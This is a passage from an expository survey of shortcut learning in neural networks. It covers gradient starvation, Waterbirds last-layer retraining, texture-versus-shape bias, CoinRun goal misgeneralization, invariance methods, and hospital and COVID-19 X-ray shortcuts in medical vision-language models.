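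where *w*ₛ and *w*_c are random directions of length 1. Raising *α*ₛ amplifies the shortcut without changing how well it predicts the label. In a photograph, this is like making the background larger while the animal stays the same size. Hermann and colleagues also varied availability in a second way, by passing a feature through random nonlinear layers that a network must undo to recover it.

Some use of the shortcut is sensible, because two noisy clues can be better than one. The measure of shortcut bias therefore compares the trained network with the best possible classifier. Both classify 900 test points that cover all combinations of the two features evenly. If *ŷ* is the answer, +1 or −1, then

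reliance = |average of *ŷ*·sign(*z*ₛ)| − |average of *ŷ*·sign(*z*_c)|,

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best classifier.

Reliance is +1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core feature. With a predictivity of 85% for the shortcut and 90% for the core feature, and the noise correlation of 0.6 used in the experiments, the best classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times as much weight as the shortcut and has a reliance of about −0.67. A network that used both features equally would have a reliance of 0 and a shortcut bias of 0.67, the difference between its reliance and the best classifier's.

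When both features were 90% predictive, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on this shortcut even when it was less predictive than the other feature. Deeper networks were more biased toward the shortcut. Linear networks showed little bias, but adding a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it.

The best classifier for this task is linear, so the task does not require a nonlinear network. The nonlinear networks could have matched the linear ones by giving the amplified feature a proportionally smaller weight, but training did not produce this solution.

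Hermann and colleagues support the contrast with a proof about very wide networks with one hidden layer. The linear version is equally sensitive to the two features however much either is amplified. The ReLU version is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product *αμ*. Doubling the availability of the 85% feature gives it a product of 2.07, against 1.28 for the 90% feature, so the ReLU network is more sensitive to the less predictive feature. The theorem gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. The proof also assumes that the noise is small and uses an approximation in place of the exact formula for ReLU networks.

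Similar effects appear in images. In one dataset, the colour of a circle and the colour of a square each predicted the label, and ResNet-18 relied too much on the circle when it covered more of the picture. In photographs of birds, making the background smaller or removing its colour improved the network's accuracy on birds in misleading surroundings. Backgrounds may become shortcuts so often partly because they usually cover more of an image than the animal does.

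### Gradient starvation

One explanation is that once an easy feature has reduced the network's errors, little training signal is left for a hard one. The objection to the natural abstraction hypothesis relies on the same effect. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for it, in a setting where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

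Consider a linear classifier with two features that always agree with the label, the first with the value 3*y* and the second with the value *y*. The classifier's margin, its score for the right label, is *m* = 3*w*₁ + *w*₂, and the logistic loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The gradient updates are proportional to

3(1 − *p*) for *w*₁ and (1 − *p*) for *w*₂,

where *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) is the probability given to the right label. The weight *w*₁ grows three times as fast and multiplies a value three times as large, so the first feature supplies 90% of the margin.

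If training starts from zero and stops when *p* reaches 0.99, the second feature supplies a tenth of the margin. On an input that lacks the first feature, *p* is 0.61. If the classifier had trained for the same time on data containing only the second feature, *p* would be 0.90. The second feature's initial update was the same in both cases, so the difference arises entirely because the first feature reduced the error. When the two features disagree, the classifier assigns a probability of 0.02 to the label indicated by the second feature.

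*Gradient Starvation* (2020) generalises this to very wide networks and gives a formal definition. If *s*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i*, and *z*ⱼ* is the trained network's response to feature *j*, then feature *i* starves feature *j* when

d*z*ⱼ*/d(*s*ᵢ²) < 0.

The paper proves that when two features of unequal strength are coupled, meaning that the same training examples contain both, strengthening one weakens the network's final response to the other.

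The paper also shows the effect in a network with 500 hidden units that separates two curved groups of points. When a straight line cannot quite separate the groups, the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. When the groups are moved slightly apart, so that a straight line just fits between them, the network barely uses the vertical coordinate. Penalising large outputs restored the curved boundary, but training for longer or adding dropout did not. The penalty works because it stops the network from making its errors negligible by increasing its confidence in one feature.

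Starvation does not always harm a network. *Gradient Starvation* notes that ignoring weaker features can prevent overfitting if the dominant feature remains reliable after training.

### Shortcuts as large eigenvalues

A broader account uses the neural tangent kernel, a table that records how strongly a small training step on one example changes the output for another. Its eigenvectors are patterns of outputs across the training examples, such as "high for every image with grass", that training can adjust independently of one another. Each has an eigenvalue *λ*ᵢ, which sets how quickly the network learns it:

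remaining error along pattern *i* = initial error × e^(−*ηλ*ᵢ*t*),

where *η* is the learning rate and *t* is the training time. This formula holds for squared error in an infinitely wide network, whose kernel stays fixed during training.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, applied this account to linear networks trained on clusters of points. In the simplest case, the clusters' centres lie at right angles to each other, one unit from the origin. If cluster *k* holds a share *π*ₖ of the data, and the average variance within clusters is *σ*², then

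eigenvalue = *σ*² + *π*ₖ,  final weight = *π*ₖ/(*σ*² + *π*ₖ),

ignoring the sign of the weight. Suppose that examples with the shortcut form a cluster with 95% of the data, the exceptions form one with 5%, and *σ*² is 0.5. When the error along the large cluster's direction has fallen to 1% of its initial value, the error along the small one's is still 17%. After training has finished, the weights are 0.66 and 0.09. If *σ*² were 0.001, they would be 0.999 and 0.98.

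In this setting, the network therefore learns shortcuts faster and, if the data are scattered enough, also gives them more weight in the end. Longer training can remove only the first advantage. The unequal final weights are the best linear fit to the training data under squared error, so minimising this error more thoroughly will not equalise them.

This result and the finding of Hermann and colleagues that linear networks are nearly unbiased concern different causes of shortcut learning, though they seem to conflict. Hermann and colleagues amplified one feature and proved their theorem for small noise, while Lim and colleagues made one group of examples more common and allowed large variance within the groups.

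Lim and colleagues also show that the output penalty from *Gradient Starvation* only partly corrects the bias towards larger clusters. As the penalty becomes very strong, the relative weights approach those learned with squared error, which still favour the larger clusters.

The kernel account has limits. Features with larger eigenvalues do not always get more weight, because moving a cluster's centre further from the origin raises the eigenvalue but can lower the final weight. The evidence from nonlinear networks is also weaker than the theory. In a ResNet-18, labels based on shortcuts matched the large eigenvalues better than the true labels did, but Lim and colleagues had chosen those shortcut labels from the network's own predictions, which makes the match less surprising. Li and colleagues reach a similar theoretical conclusion about speed and add that noise can overwhelm core features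 that are not aligned with the main directions in which the data vary.

### Birds on the wrong background

These theories explain why a network relies on a shortcut, but such a network may still have learned the core feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that networks often learn both features and give the shortcut too much weight in the last layer.

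The main example is Waterbirds, a set of 4,795 training images made by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of places. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. About 95% of each kind appear on a matching background, so only about 185 images show landbirds on water and 55 show waterbirds on land. The test images include many more mismatches. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, which is the network's accuracy on the one of the four bird and background combinations that it classifies worst.

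Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on several versions of the data, then tested each network on the ordinary test images and on images of the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
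| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without mismatched images correctly classified at least 94% of each kind of bird on a grey background. It could use information about the birds, but a misleading background usually outweighed that information. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's score for an image was roughly the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. If a duck contributes 2 points towards "waterbird" and a forest contributes 3 towards "landbird", the network classifies the image as "landbird".

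The last row is a reason to interpret worst-group accuracy cautiously. A network trained only on grey backgrounds could not have learned the shortcut, yet it scored about the same on ordinary backgrounds as the network trained on 95% matches. Unfamiliar backgrounds can evidently lower the accuracy of a network that never learned to use them, so a low score alone does not prove that a network relies on a shortcut.

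In the main experiment, they trained a network on the standard data, froze all but the last layer, and replaced that layer with a new one fitted to a small set of separate images in which all four groups were equally common. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly higher than the 91.4% reached by a leading method that used group labels while training the whole network. Average accuracy, weighted by how common the groups were in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background had been a useful clue for most images.

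The new last layer could only reweight features the frozen layers already computed, so those layers must have represented the birds well. The same method raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3% at recognising blond hair in celebrity photographs, where few of the blond people were men.

Whether the bird or the background is the core feature or the shortcut depends on the task. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks to name the background instead of the bird, the networks relied too heavily on the bird.

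Removing the information about birds from the network trained on matching backgrounds might therefore hardly change its accuracy on matching images, even though it can recognise birds.

### Where the bird features came from

The Waterbirds networks had already learned many visual features from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, before they were trained on the biased data. The result therefore shows that useful bird features remained after training on biased data, but not that the networks learned them from that data.

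Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with networks trained from random weights. Each image had an easy top half, a handwritten 0 or 1, and a harder bottom half that determined the label. The bottom half showed a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the top half matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a new readout recovered the bottom half almost as well as a network trained on that half alone. When the top half always matched, the original networks got 0% accuracy in the worst group. A new readout still recovered the digits and clothes with high accuracy, but not the vehicles.

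A further control weakens the evidence for the digits and clothes. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks on only the top halves of the images, then fitted a new last layer on whole images. Accuracy was 92.5% for the digits and 92.1% for the clothes, compared with 61.4% for the vehicles. Features learned from zeros and ones were evidently general enough to describe other simple shapes. Much of what a readout recovers after training with a perfect shortcut may therefore be general visual information that the network would have acquired anyway.

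These results are compatible with those of Shah and colleagues, who used the same digits and vehicles but with a perfect shortcut, and measured what the networks relied on. The exceptions in the 95% and 99% versions maintained the training signal for the core feature, as a few pictures of cows on beaches would. But exceptions do not guarantee that a network will learn the core feature, since the networks trained on 49 perfect features apparently memorised their exceptions.

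### When retraining the last layer is not enough

How well the lower layers separate the two features limits how well retraining the last layer can work. In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) looked for units that respond to only one of the two features. They used heatmaps to estimate which part of an image drives each unit, and measured how much of each heatmap fell on the shortcut.

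The second dataset contained photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch beside them, but none of the malignant ones in the training data did. In a ResNet-18, some units focused almost entirely on the patch and others on the lesion, but some switched between the two from image to image. Vision transformers had no such clear group of units for the patch shortcut.

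Le and colleagues refitted the last layer on balanced data, with patches added to some of the malignant test images.

| Network | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 99% | 57% | 37% |
| Last layer refitted | 81% | 99% | 75% | 51% |
| Patch units removed, then last layer refitted | 81% | 99% | 77% | 56% |

Accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch improved after the refit, but this does not show that the network relied less on the patch, because a patch lowered accuracy on malignant lesions by 20 percentage points before the refit and by 24 points after it. Among lesions without a patch, the refitted network classified more of every kind as malignant, which also explains why its accuracy on benign ones fell. Removing the patch units before the refit reduced the difference to 21 points, no better than in the original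 network.

The researchers also cite earlier evidence that retraining the last layer on balanced data works much like pruning. It cuts off many of the units that encode the shortcut, but the others still contain information about it. An engineer must know the shortcut in advance to assemble the balanced data. It is also important to use images the network wasn't trained on, because it may have memorised the exceptions in its training set. Kirichenko and colleagues got worse results when they reused training images.

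### Simple features take up more of the representation

When Le and colleagues plotted the last layer's activity as a two-dimensional map, images with the same background lay close together, in some cases closer than images of the same kind of bird. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) shows why the feature that dominates such a map may not be the one that matters most to the network's output.

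They trained networks to report two independent features through separate outputs. The easy one was the value of a single input. The hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. The networks learned both perfectly, and both were equally important to the task. The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer's activity each feature explained, using

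*R*² = 1 − (variance left after predicting the activity from the feature)/(total variance).

The easy feature explained far more of the variation in the network's activity than the hard feature did. A plot of the two directions along which activity varied most showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no trace of the hard one. The easy feature's share of the variation kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature.

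A feature can account for little of a layer's variance and still be fully available to the next layer. Suppose a layer has two units with activities 5*a* and *b*, where *a* and *b* are independent features, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Feature *a* accounts for 96% of the variance and *b* for 4%, but the next layer can recover both exactly by giving the second unit a weight five times as large. An experimenter who kept only the direction with the most variance would lose *b* completely.

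Learning order explains part of the gap. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. Another part arises because a network can compute a hard feature in many ways. It might represent intermediate results, such as whether the first two inputs differ, which *R*² for the final answer does not measure. When the researchers counted every pattern of the relevant inputs and also taught the hard feature first, the gap vanished.

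How much variance a feature explained also depended on properties unrelated to its role. Features present in 10% of examples explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. In transformers that output several features in sequence, the earlier ones generally explained more variance in the layer just before the output.

The bias towards simple features was common but not universal. When trained to report colour, texture and shape, ordinary convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, as expected, because it was the easiest to learn. ResNets represented shape most strongly, although they learned it most slowly. With some training methods, moderate dropout slightly reversed the bias in small networks. Researchers therefore cannot correct for the bias by assuming that the feature with the most variance is always the simplest.

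## Evidence from changed environments and deployed systems

The most direct way to expose a shortcut is to change something that doesn't affect the correct answer, such as the grass around a cow, and check whether the network still answers correctly. Changing only one thing is hard. A cow on a beach also stands in brighter light and in front of a different horizon, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the missing grass caused the error. Researchers can control what changes by editing the pictures, but different edits have led them to opposite conclusions about the same type of network.

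### A cat with an elephant's skin

People recognise objects mainly by shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the same is true of convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters across a whole image. The researchers used style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images in which shape and texture came from different objects, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and four networks then sorted the images into 16 categories.

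When answers matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50. AlexNet chose shape most often of the four networks, at 42.9%. All four had correctly classified the original objects and textures, so they could recognise each cue on its own. The percentages exclude answers that matched neither cue, and a substantial share of the images were hard for both people and networks.

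Geirhos and colleagues suspected that texture alone was enough to classify the training pictures. A network that could only use patches of 9 × 9 pixels, too small to show most objects' outlines, had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. They then redrew every training picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. Trained and tested on the redrawn pictures, the small-patch network reached only 10.0% top-five accuracy, but a ResNet-50 reached 79.0%. This ResNet-50 also classified by shape in 81% of the conflicts between shape and texture, so the preference for texture came from the data and not only from the network's design.

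Changing the environment also affected the two versions of ResNet-50 differently. The one trained on redrawn pictures scored 82.6% on ordinary ones, while the one trained on ordinary pictures scored 16.4% on redrawn ones. One would expect this difference if texture were a shortcut. But redrawn pictures are also unfamiliar in other ways, and unfamiliarity alone can lower accuracy, as with the bird networks trained on grey backgrounds.

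### Removing one cue at a time

Later researchers questioned whether the two cues had been equally strong. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so an image contains far more elephant skin than cat outline. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) masked the background in white and then gradually restored it. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose as more of the background was restored.

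Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that the "texture" cue also contained colour and fragments of outline. Participants in the original experiment answered by clicking icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt an object's overall outline, they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up smaller parts, which they call local shape. They smoothed away texture with a filter that mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale. The table below gives accuracy on the edited pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

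| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP, a transformer trained on images with captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50's performance fell much more when local shape was broken up than when texture was smoothed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. Training the same design with modern methods more than doubled the score on the 6 × 6 shuffle.

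Comparing the columns is risky because the edits were not equally strong. By the researchers' measures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. Part of the difference between 79.5% and 27.6% may therefore reflect how much of each cue the edit removed. Comparing rows is safer, since people and networks saw the same edited pictures. But shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, and a network trained on similar distortions may handle them better for that reason alone.

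The two experiments can also give different results because they measure different things. Suppose a network adds up points for each category. A cat's fur contributes 3 points to "cat" and its shape contributes 2, while elephant skin contributes 3 points to "elephant". Given a cat with elephant skin, the network answers "elephant", by 3 points to 2. Given an ordinary cat, it answers "cat", and it would still do so if either the fur or the shape were removed. A forced choice would therefore show a complete preference for texture, even though removing texture would not reduce the network's accuracy.

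A forced choice measures which cue a network follows when two cues disagree. Removing a cue measures how much worse the network does when the remaining cues still agree. This can miss the network's use of a cue if another cue can replace it, just as ablating one of two redundant units can miss that unit's role. Burgert and colleagues partly addressed this by removing two cues at once. Networks did best when only shape remained, worse when only texture remained, and very badly when only colour remained.

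Whether texture is a shortcut depends on the task, so neither experiment settles the question. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on satellite images, smoothing the texture substantially reduced performance. Ploughed fields and housing estates differ largely in texture, so texture may be part of what defines those classes. In several kinds of medical image, removing colour reduced performance the most, and doctors also use colour when they examine skin or stained tissue.

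### The coin at the end of the level

An image classifier that relies on a shortcut gives a wrong label, but an agent (a system trained to act in an environment) may carry out a long, competent series of actions towards the wrong goal.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level. It still avoided the obstacles, so it had kept its skills. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, and distinguish it from failures in which the agent can no longer do anything useful.

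Success rates can hide the problem, because an agent that runs to the right will bump into many coins by accident. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding hazards. Watching the agent was more informative, since it went straight past coins it could have collected.

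The agent's behaviour was consistent with at least two wrong goals, moving right and reaching the wall. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent went through all 114 times it reached the wall, which supports "move right". But the critic, a network trained with the agent to estimate how much reward is still to come, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The two networks had therefore learned different proxies for the coin.

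Moving the coin in training largely solved the problem. When the coin's position was random in 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often in tests, and more variation helped further. This fits the earlier argument about exceptions to a shortcut. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that trained with coins only in the rightmost fifth of each level and then found coins anywhere.

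The amount of variation needed depends on the environment. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they scattered the cheese over a wider area around that corner, the agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

Sometimes training leaves the intended goal undefined. In another maze, an agent was trained to reach a yellow line, then tested with a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. It had generalised by colour instead of shape, though either was consistent with its training.

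### Invariance as a formal criterion

Moving the coin works because the link between "right-hand end" and "reward" breaks, while the link between "coin" and "reward" holds. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical test. They assume data from several environments, such as different farms or different laboratory conditions. If *Y* is the target and *X*_S is a chosen set of features, the set is invariant when

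P(*Y* | *X*_S) is the same in every environment.

The features themselves may become more or less common from one environment to the next. Only their relation to the target has to stay fixed. If 90% of the photographs with grass contain a cow on one farm and 60% do on another, grass fails the test. In the linear version, the requirement is

*Y*ᵉ = *μ* + *X*ᵉ*γ* + *ε*ᵉ,

where *e* labels the environment, the weights *γ* are zero for features outside the set, and the noise *ε*ᵉ has the same distribution everywhere and is independent of the features in the set. Peters and colleagues prove that the direct causes of *Y* satisfy this as long as the environments differ through interventions on other variables and not on *Y* itself.

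Other sets of features may pass too, so the procedure reports only the features common to every set that passes. If all the environments are identical, the data are not enough to distinguish a cause from a mere correlate. If the data are also normally distributed, every set passes, including the empty one, so the procedure reports no features.

Searching through sets of features is impractical when the features are pixels. In 2019, Martin Arjovsky and three colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization, which trains a network to find invariant features by itself. One part of the network, Φ, turns the input into features, and another, *w*, turns the features into an answer. If *R*ₑ is the average error in environment *e*, training tries to

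minimise Σₑ *R*ₑ(*w*∘Φ), provided that *w* is the best possible readout of Φ in every environment.

A network that used grass would need different readouts for the first and second farms, which would break the condition.

The condition can fail to exclude shortcuts when there are too few environments. Suppose the label *y* is +1 or −1 and two shortcuts each equal the label times some strength, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Their strengths are 2 and 1 in one environment and 1 and 2 in another. Neither shortcut is invariant alone, but their sum equals 3*y* plus noise of the same size in both environments, so a network that adds them satisfies the condition and is right 98% of the time. If both strengths are −1 in a new environment, the network is right only 8% of the time. In 2021, Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that, in a linear setting, the number of environments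 generally has to exceed the number of shortcut features for the condition to exclude the shortcuts.

Invariance methods have also brought little improvement. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz compared a range of methods designed for changed environments, including invariant risk minimization, on seven image datasets. When they tuned every method with equal care, none beat ordinary training on the pooled data by more than about a percentage point on average. The invariance criterion could still be right, because the available environments may have differed too little, or in the wrong ways, to reveal what was invariant.

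### Pneumonia and the hospital

Hospitals provide naturally different environments. The pneumonia network mentioned earlier, which had learned the shortcut of recognising the hospital, comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, but in only 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

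The researchers measured performance by the AUC, which is the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than one without. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

Most of the network's 0.931 score came from telling the hospitals apart. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, using nothing but the hospital, gives 0.861. The network scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. Both scores were about the same as those of networks trained on each hospital separately, so pooling the data had hardly helped the network distinguish sick patients from healthy ones in the same hospital.

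Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital from the X-ray, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Most regions of the image contained information that identified the hospital, not just the corner with the metal token. As with any decoding result, this does not show that the pneumonia network used the information.

The evidence that the model used the shortcut comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues built versions of the training set that differed only in the pneumonia rate at each site. Every version had 10,000 patients from each site and the same overall pneumonia rate.

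| Pneumonia rate in training (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUC, same two places | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly an X-ray's hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on, but this advantage disappeared on X-rays from Indiana. It is less certain that performance on the Indiana X-rays fell, because only 39 of them showed pneumonia and the margins of error overlap.

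Different rates of disease also create a problem for the invariance criterion. Suppose a certain shadow appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of other patients, in every hospital. At Mount Sinai's rate, a patient with the shadow has an 81% chance of pneumonia. At Indiana's rate, the chance is 7%. The shadow is a genuine sign of the disease, but its relation to the diagnosis is not invariant. This happens because the shadow is an effect of pneumonia, not a cause, and the hospitals differ in how common pneumonia is.

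### What hospital data add and lack

Real data contain shortcuts that nobody would have thought to build into an experiment. Zech and colleagues found that a network could distinguish images from Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken on its wards without error. They noticed only after looking through the images that the two used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's files were stored with inverted colours. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so even a network meant for one hospital could learn to use these differences to predict it.

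Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a tube. A network that had learned to detect the tube could miss patients who had not been treated yet. Testing it at other hospitals might not reveal the problem, because they use chest tubes too.

Hospital data lack experimental control. Mount Sinai's patients were often too ill to leave the ward, while Indiana's were all outpatients. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. A drop in accuracy between hospitals could therefore come from a shortcut, different patients or different labels. The experiment with matched rates removed one of these differences but not the others. Zech and colleagues also used old X-rays and a simulated screening task, so they measured the network's errors,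 not what happened to patients.

### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. They had typically collected X-rays of infected patients from one source and those of other people from another, so any difference between the sources also predicted the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on data assembled in the same way, with 408 positive images from publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH.

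Their networks did very well on new X-rays from the same sources, but lost half of their performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. Simpler networks lost as much. A gap remained even when an X-ray counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, which makes it less likely that the drop occurred just because "positive" meant different things in the two datasets.

DeGrave and colleagues then edited the X-rays directly, swapping the small markers that show the patient's left or right side between one positive and one negative image. The swap cut the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and raised them by a factor of about a million for the negative image. Swapping random patches of the same size almost always changed the odds far less. Because the lungs in each image stayed the same, this is much stronger evidence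 of a shortcut than the drop in performance at new hospitals.

Networks trained on the Spanish data, where both kinds of X-ray came from the same region, still did well on familiar sources and badly on unfamiliar ones. The researchers also could not train the network to ignore where an image came from, because the source and the diagnosis coincided completely in the original data. A network that discarded all information about the source would have discarded everything that distinguished patients with different diagnoses.

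Testing in a new hospital can also miss a shortcut that works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the angle of the X-ray just as well in unfamiliar hospitals. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both datasets, a network could use sex as a clue in both, which would improve its test score instead of exposing the shortcut.

Researchers can instead search the data for shortcuts before training a detector. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks trained to respond only to particular shortcuts. With these networks, researchers found that image sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other kinds of shortcuts. According to *A Pipeline for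 Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, a review a year into the pandemic found few clinically viable systems, and shortcut learning was a major reason.

Engineers who already know the shortcut can try to remove it from the network. Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues did this for the coloured patches beside benign skin lesions in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (April 2026). They trained a sparse autoencoder on a ResNet-50's activity and silenced the 1% of its learned features that were most correlated with the patches. With 25 labelled images from each group, accuracy on the worst group, malignant lesions with a patch, rose from 33.5% to 74.9%, and average accuracy over the four groups rose from 71.6% to 83.0%.

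Retraining the last layer on the same few images lowered worst-group accuracy to 20.6%, but with 200 images per group it reached 73.0%. In AlexNet, retraining with 200 images gave higher worst-group accuracy than ablation (66.1% versus 58.9%). Ablation can therefore help correct a known shortcut, but how well it works depends on how cleanly a network separates the shortcut from the core feature.

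### Medical models that answer without the image

Newer medical systems are often vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in words. The question can be the shortcut. If most questions that mention a particular disease have the answer "yes", a model can score well without using the scan.

The simplest test is to leave out the image, as *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) did with questions from two medical journals. Without images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on one set, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the other. On 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image, GPT-5 still got 37.7% right, when guessing would give 20%. Its accuracy fell to 20% when the researchers replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones, so GPT-5 had been inferring the answer from the familiar combination of options.

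Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found that four leading models, since superseded, kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks without the images. The models often described the missing images in detail. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Evidently a benchmark can contain enough textual shortcuts for a model to score well without ever seeing an X-ray.

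Some benchmarks are harder to exploit. *OpenMedReason* (2026) reports that blank images lowered accuracy by roughly 25% for all five models tested. The drop can also vary between models on the same questions. On 60 Italian medical questions, *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) found that replacing the image lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 27.9 percentage points.

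The share of accuracy that survives without the image is hard to interpret, partly because it includes lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 60% with the image and 50% without it keeps 83% of its accuracy, even though 50% is what guessing would score. The share also depends on how a model responds when the image is missing. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on the 175 questions without images because it often refused to answer, which is arguably the right response.

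Replacing the image avoids some of these problems. Gu and colleagues chose 40 questions and replaced each picture with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they interpret as a sign of brittle visual reasoning. But a model that did not use the images would have repeated its old answers and scored at most 16.7%. GPT-5 must therefore have changed its answer to match the new picture in at least 35% of cases.

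Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, added a control for the effect of swapping images. They asked models yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether a particular finding was present. They then replaced the X-ray with either another patient's X-ray that had the same correct answer or one that had the opposite answer. A model that uses the relevant evidence should change its answer only when the correct answer changes. The table shows how many initially correct answers changed.

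| System | Replacement with the same correct answer | Replacement with the opposite correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Image-only classifier | 17.7% | 59.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

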